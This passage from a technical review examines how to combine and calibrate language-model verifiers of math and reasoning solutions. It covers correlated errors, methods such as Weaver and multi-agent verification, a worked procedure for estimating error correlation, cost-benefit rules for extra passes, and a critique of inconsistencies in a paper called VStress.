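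The study also measures each verifier alone, so it doesn't show how much a verifier from a second model family adds after a self-check. Models from different families still make many of the same errors, as Kohli found with a panel of nine judges. Lu and colleagues found that the benefit also depends on the task, with larger gains in mathematics and logic than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

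### Different prompts for the same model

Prompts can direct each check to a different aspect of the solution. Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, built 20 verifiers from two models, Gemini-1.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini. Some checked mathematical correctness and others checked logic or units, and they used different methods, such as going step by step or rephrasing the solution. The system generated 16 solutions to each problem and returned the one with the most approvals.

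One of their tests compares a varied set of verifiers with the single best verifier asked the same number of times. On 300 general-knowledge questions, the varied set did better for all four generators, by 0.4 to 2.3 points (one to seven questions). On 100 graduate-level science questions, it was ahead by 1, 3 and 8 points for three generators and behind by 6 for the fourth. This is weak evidence that variety helps, and since the varied sets could include both models, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts.

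Self-verification improved only slightly on majority voting. When the generator and all the verifiers were the same model, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on MATH problems rose from 69.0% for a single solution to 76.0%, but taking the most common of 16 answers gave 74.7%. Across two models and four benchmarks, the self-verifiers beat that vote by an average of 0.4 points. Sets chosen from both models' verifiers did 1.4 points better than the self-verifiers, although on MATH they raised Gemini-1.5-Flash's accuracy by 7 points and lowered GPT-4o-mini's by 3.

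Narrow prompts also need a suitable voting rule. Lifshitz and colleagues give an example in which a unit-conversion verifier approved a wrong solution because the problem contained no units. In a vote, that approval counts in the solution's favor. Under the all-accept rule, the approval does no harm, but each added prompt could reject a correct solution.

Changing how much of the solution the model reads may work better than changing the instructions. For example, the progressive proof checks did nearly as well as 12 identical checks and used far less compute.

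### Weighting many weak verifiers

A system with many verifiers can give more weight to the reliable ones. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, which combines 33 reward models and language-model judges. Weaver estimates each one's reliability almost entirely from how often the verifiers agree, using correct answers for only about 1% of the questions.

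The method assumes that verifiers err independently once correctness is known. Two verifiers should then both accept a share

p·β₁β₂ + (1 − p)·α₁α₂

of all solutions, where p is the share that is correct. The left-out quantity, how often they actually both accept, can be counted without labels. With enough pairs of verifiers, Weaver can solve these equations approximately for every α and β, and it then uses the estimates as weights.

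This calculation is unreliable when verifiers share errors. If two verifiers accept the same wrong solutions, they agree more often than α₁α₂ predicts, and this extra agreement tends to inflate their estimated accuracy. For example, entering one verifier twice would make both copies look very reliable. Weaver is therefore better suited to different models than to repeated runs of one model.

The results are strong even though the assumption can't be exactly true. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 solutions to each question, and Weaver picked one. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 87.7%, compared with 72.2% for picking the most common answer and 91.9% for choosing perfectly among the 100. A self-verification method scored about 68%, no better than taking the first solution. The researchers also explore a refinement that groups questions by their share of correct solutions, which someone without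 labels would not know.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also compared adding verifiers with taking more scores from each one by changing its prompt or temperature. The extra scores brought modest improvements. Adding verifiers worked better, but those gains shrank too, which the researchers attribute to correlated biases on hard examples. *Weaver*, a shorter account of the project by Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, reports that when at least 20 verifiers agreed on a science question, they were right 91% of the time, so even that much agreement left some errors.

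### Training a better verifier

Training can change what a verifier detects without adding another model. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models to judge their own solutions to mathematics problems. They then tested the models on solutions by a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model size | Verification accuracy before training | After training to solve problems | After training to verify |
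|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Verification training helped the smallest model most. For the largest, it beat ordinary problem-solving training by less than a point, so the paper's claim that learning to solve problems doesn't improve checking is weaker at that size. The training also excluded every problem the model got wrong on all its attempts. Excluding them made training more stable, but blind spots due to missing knowledge are probably most common on those problems.

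Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, address missing knowledge more directly. They give the reference solution to a copy of the verifier, which can then locate errors much more easily. They then train the ordinary verifier to produce the same criticism without the reference. When both verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, the trained verifier's precision was roughly three to five times that of the untrained one. Training only on whether verdicts were right helped much less.

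These results come from loops in which Qwen3-8B revised its solution after each rejection. To separate the effect of the written feedback from that of the verdicts, the researchers replaced all verdicts with correct ones. Feedback from the trained verifier still raised accuracy on hard problems by 3.2 points more than feedback from the untrained one, so a filter that only accepts or rejects solutions would lose part of the improvement. The method also needs reference solutions for training, and an incorrect one could train the verifier to mark sound reasoning as wrong.

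Neither paper reports how correlated the errors are between two runs of the trained verifier. Training could lower α and still raise ρ if the verifier learns to reliably catch the errors it used to catch only sometimes, but still misses the ones it never caught.

### Running code or a proof checker

A program's errors can be very different from a language model's, because how plausible the arithmetic looks doesn't affect the program's calculation. A proof checker such as Lean goes further and tests every step of a proof written in a formal language. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that Lean can't process all mathematical proofs. Someone also has to translate the problem into a form either tool can use.

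In the cookie problem, for example, the model might translate "four batches of two dozen" as 4 × 12. The program would then compute 48 ÷ 16 and confirm the wrong answer of 3. A proof checker would likewise accept a valid proof that each person eats three cookies if the proof assumed that a batch holds 12. Rerunning the tool won't catch this error, but a second model could translate the problem separately. A person can also compare the translation with the original, which is usually much quicker than checking a long proof.

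Code that a model writes as a verifier can also be wrong in other ways, like the banking program that rejected every valid solution.

### Estimating ρ from two verdicts

None of these methods guarantees different errors, so a user has to measure them. Han sets out a procedure for repeated runs of one verifier:

1. Have the generator solve problems with known answers, and collect its wrong solutions. Errors from another model won't do, because the verifier may treat them differently.
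2. Read the solutions to confirm that they are wrong.
3. Run the verifier at least twice on each one, with the prompt and temperature that the real system will use.
4. Count how many solutions both runs accept, how many only one accepts and how many neither accepts.

Suppose 100 wrong solutions give these invented counts: both runs accept 20, one run accepts 20 and neither accepts 60. The 200 verdicts include 2 × 20 + 20 = 60 acceptances, so α is 0.30. Both runs accept a share m₂ = 0.20, compared with 0.30² = 0.09 if the errors were independent. The correlation is therefore

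ρ = (m₂ − α²) / (α(1 − α)) = (0.20 − 0.09) / (0.30 × 0.70) ≈ 0.52.

With only 100 solutions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.71. With 400, it would be half as wide. The calibration problems should also resemble those in actual use, because the mix of easy and hard problems affects ρ, as Xin warns.

The same test works for a candidate verifier from another model family. If that verifier rejects 15 of the 20 solutions that passed twice, it adds far more than a third run of the first verifier is likely to.

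### Why a blind spot takes many more runs

Two verdicts are enough to estimate ρ because ρ depends only on how often one run accepts and how often two runs both accept. They are much less useful for predicting the result of a long series of checks. In the example, 20 of the 100 wrong solutions survive two passes, and anywhere from 6 to 18 could survive five. If 18 survive, the verifier has a blind spot covering 18% of the wrong solutions. If only 6 survive, it has no blind spot, and it accepts 45% of the wrong solutions two thirds of the time and never accepts the rest.

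Telling whether a verifier accepts some wrong solutions every time or only almost every time takes more runs per solution, not more solutions. Han simulated two verifiers with 4,000 wrong solutions each. One accepted 10% of them on every run, and the other accepted each solution in a same-sized share with probability 0.97 per run. Only the first verifier has a ceiling on its precision. The two verifiers' counts were nearly identical after five runs per solution but clearly different after 50. Even if a solution passes all 64 of 64 runs, the verifier could still have a nearly 5% chance of rejecting it on any given run.

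Only the 20 solutions that passed twice need another 62 runs, because any error that the verifier always accepts must be among them. This takes 1,440 verdicts in total, compared with 6,400 for 64 runs on all 100 solutions.

Wrong labels can also create the appearance of a blind spot. If ten of the 20 solutions that passed twice were actually correct, removing them would lower α from 0.30 to 0.22 and ρ from 0.52 to 0.36. Auditing only those 20 would make the verifier look better than it is, so all 100 solutions marked incorrect need checking, along with a sample of those marked correct.

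### The same measurement on correct solutions

Calculating yield also requires counts for correct solutions. Suppose the verifier checks 100 correct solutions twice each and accepts 86 both times, 8 once and 6 neither time. A single pass then accepts 90% on average, and requiring both passes to accept keeps 86%. If the rejections were independent, requiring both would keep only 81%.

A user can predict the results of later passes by fitting a Beta distribution to each set of counts. With these numbers, five passes would keep about 80% of correct solutions and 11% of wrong ones, whereas assuming independence would give 59% and 0.2%. The Beta predictions extrapolate from two verdicts, so they are less certain than the measured results for two passes.

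### When does another pass pay?

A pass has one benefit and two costs. It removes wrong solutions, but it also discards correct ones and uses computation. Another pass is worthwhile if

v × (wrong solutions removed) > u × (correct solutions lost) + c × (solutions checked),

where v is the harm from letting a wrong solution through, u is the loss from discarding a correct one and c is the cost of a pass on one solution. The three values have to be in the same units.

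The table applies this rule to 500 correct and 500 wrong solutions, using the fitted distributions. The last two columns give the benefit of the pass minus 1 for each correct solution lost and 0.05 for each check.

| Pass | Wrong solutions removed | Correct solutions lost | Solutions checked | Net benefit if v = 2 | Net benefit if v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 50 | 1,000 | 600 | 3,400 |
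| 2 | 50 | 20 | 600 | 50 | 450 |
| 3 | 22 | 12 | 530 | 5 | 180 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 | 496 | −8 | 94 |
| 5 | 8 | 7 | 474 | −14 | 54 |

If a wrong solution does twice as much harm as a lost correct one, checking should stop after three passes. If it does ten times as much harm, checking can continue for up to ten passes, assuming the verifier has no blind spot. If the verifier has the largest blind spot consistent with the two-run counts, only three passes are justified even at the higher level of harm. A few dozen extra runs on the suspicious solutions could therefore avoid seven useless passes on every future pool.

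Han derives a related rule for a verifier that never rejects correct solutions. If errors are independent, the best number of passes grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the value of a correct result and the cost of a pass. If errors are correlated and there is no blind spot, it grows as a power of that ratio. In Han's main example, making the result ten times more valuable adds about two passes when errors are independent but multiplies the best number by about 2.4 when they are correlated. More passes are worthwhile with correlated errors because each pass leaves so many errors uncaught.

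A user can also apply the rule to compare different kinds of check. Before running a fourth identical pass, they can estimate how many of the remaining wrong solutions a different verifier would remove, and at what cost. A more expensive verifier is the better choice if its net benefit is higher.

### VStress as an allocation policy

*VStress*, a paper from September 2026, turns this comparison into an automatic policy. The policy uses a labelled calibration set to estimate the conditional mutual information of each verifier it hasn't yet called on an item. It subtracts an allowance for uncertainty in the estimate, divides by the verifier's cost and calls the verifier with the highest result. It decides once it is confident enough that the solution is correct or wrong. If the budget runs out first, or no remaining verifier offers enough information for its cost, it gives no verdict.

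A separate alarm compares new verdicts with the calibration data. If they differ too much, the policy stops relying on its estimates and uses an ordinary majority vote, ending early only when the remaining votes can't change the result.

The paper compares three ways to spend about 5,120 verifier calls:

| Policy | Calls per item | Items checked | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per item | 1 | 5,120 | 60.5% |
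| Five calls per item | 5 | 1,024 | 63.8% |
| Adaptive policy | 3.4 | 1,497 | 65.4% |

The adaptive policy does best, but it beats five fixed calls by only 1.6 points. The comparison also leaves out an adaptive policy that ignores correlation, so the gain could come from stopping early instead of from choosing verifiers with different errors.

There are stronger reasons to be cautious. The controlled study takes its item identifiers from GSM8K, but its "correct" labels are an artificial repeating sequence, unrelated to whether any solution is right. It can therefore test the arithmetic of voting, but not a verifier's ability to check reasoning. In the simulation described earlier, the results for clustered errors, shared prompt causes and drift over time are identical to four decimal places to those of a simpler simulation, which used one shared source of error at three strengths. Results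 from different sources of correlation would be unlikely to match so exactly.

The values in the table on dependence between real verifiers are hard to reconcile with their labels. Error overlap falls from 0.78 for repeated runs of one model to 0.32 for models from different families, while disagreement rises from 0.11 to 0.43. Yet phi and kappa, two measures of association, also rise. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so it can't exceed the raw rate of agreement. If two verifiers disagree 43% of the time, their kappa can be at most 0.57, but the reported value is 0.74. The columns may measure something else, such as agreement with the correct label, but the table includes no explanation.

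The paper also reports that five calls to verifiers with different errors raised balanced accuracy by 8.3 points over a single call, while five calls to one verifier raised it by only 0.4 points. Conditional information predicts this pattern, but because of these inconsistencies in the paper, the numbers need independent replication before anyone uses them to set a budget.
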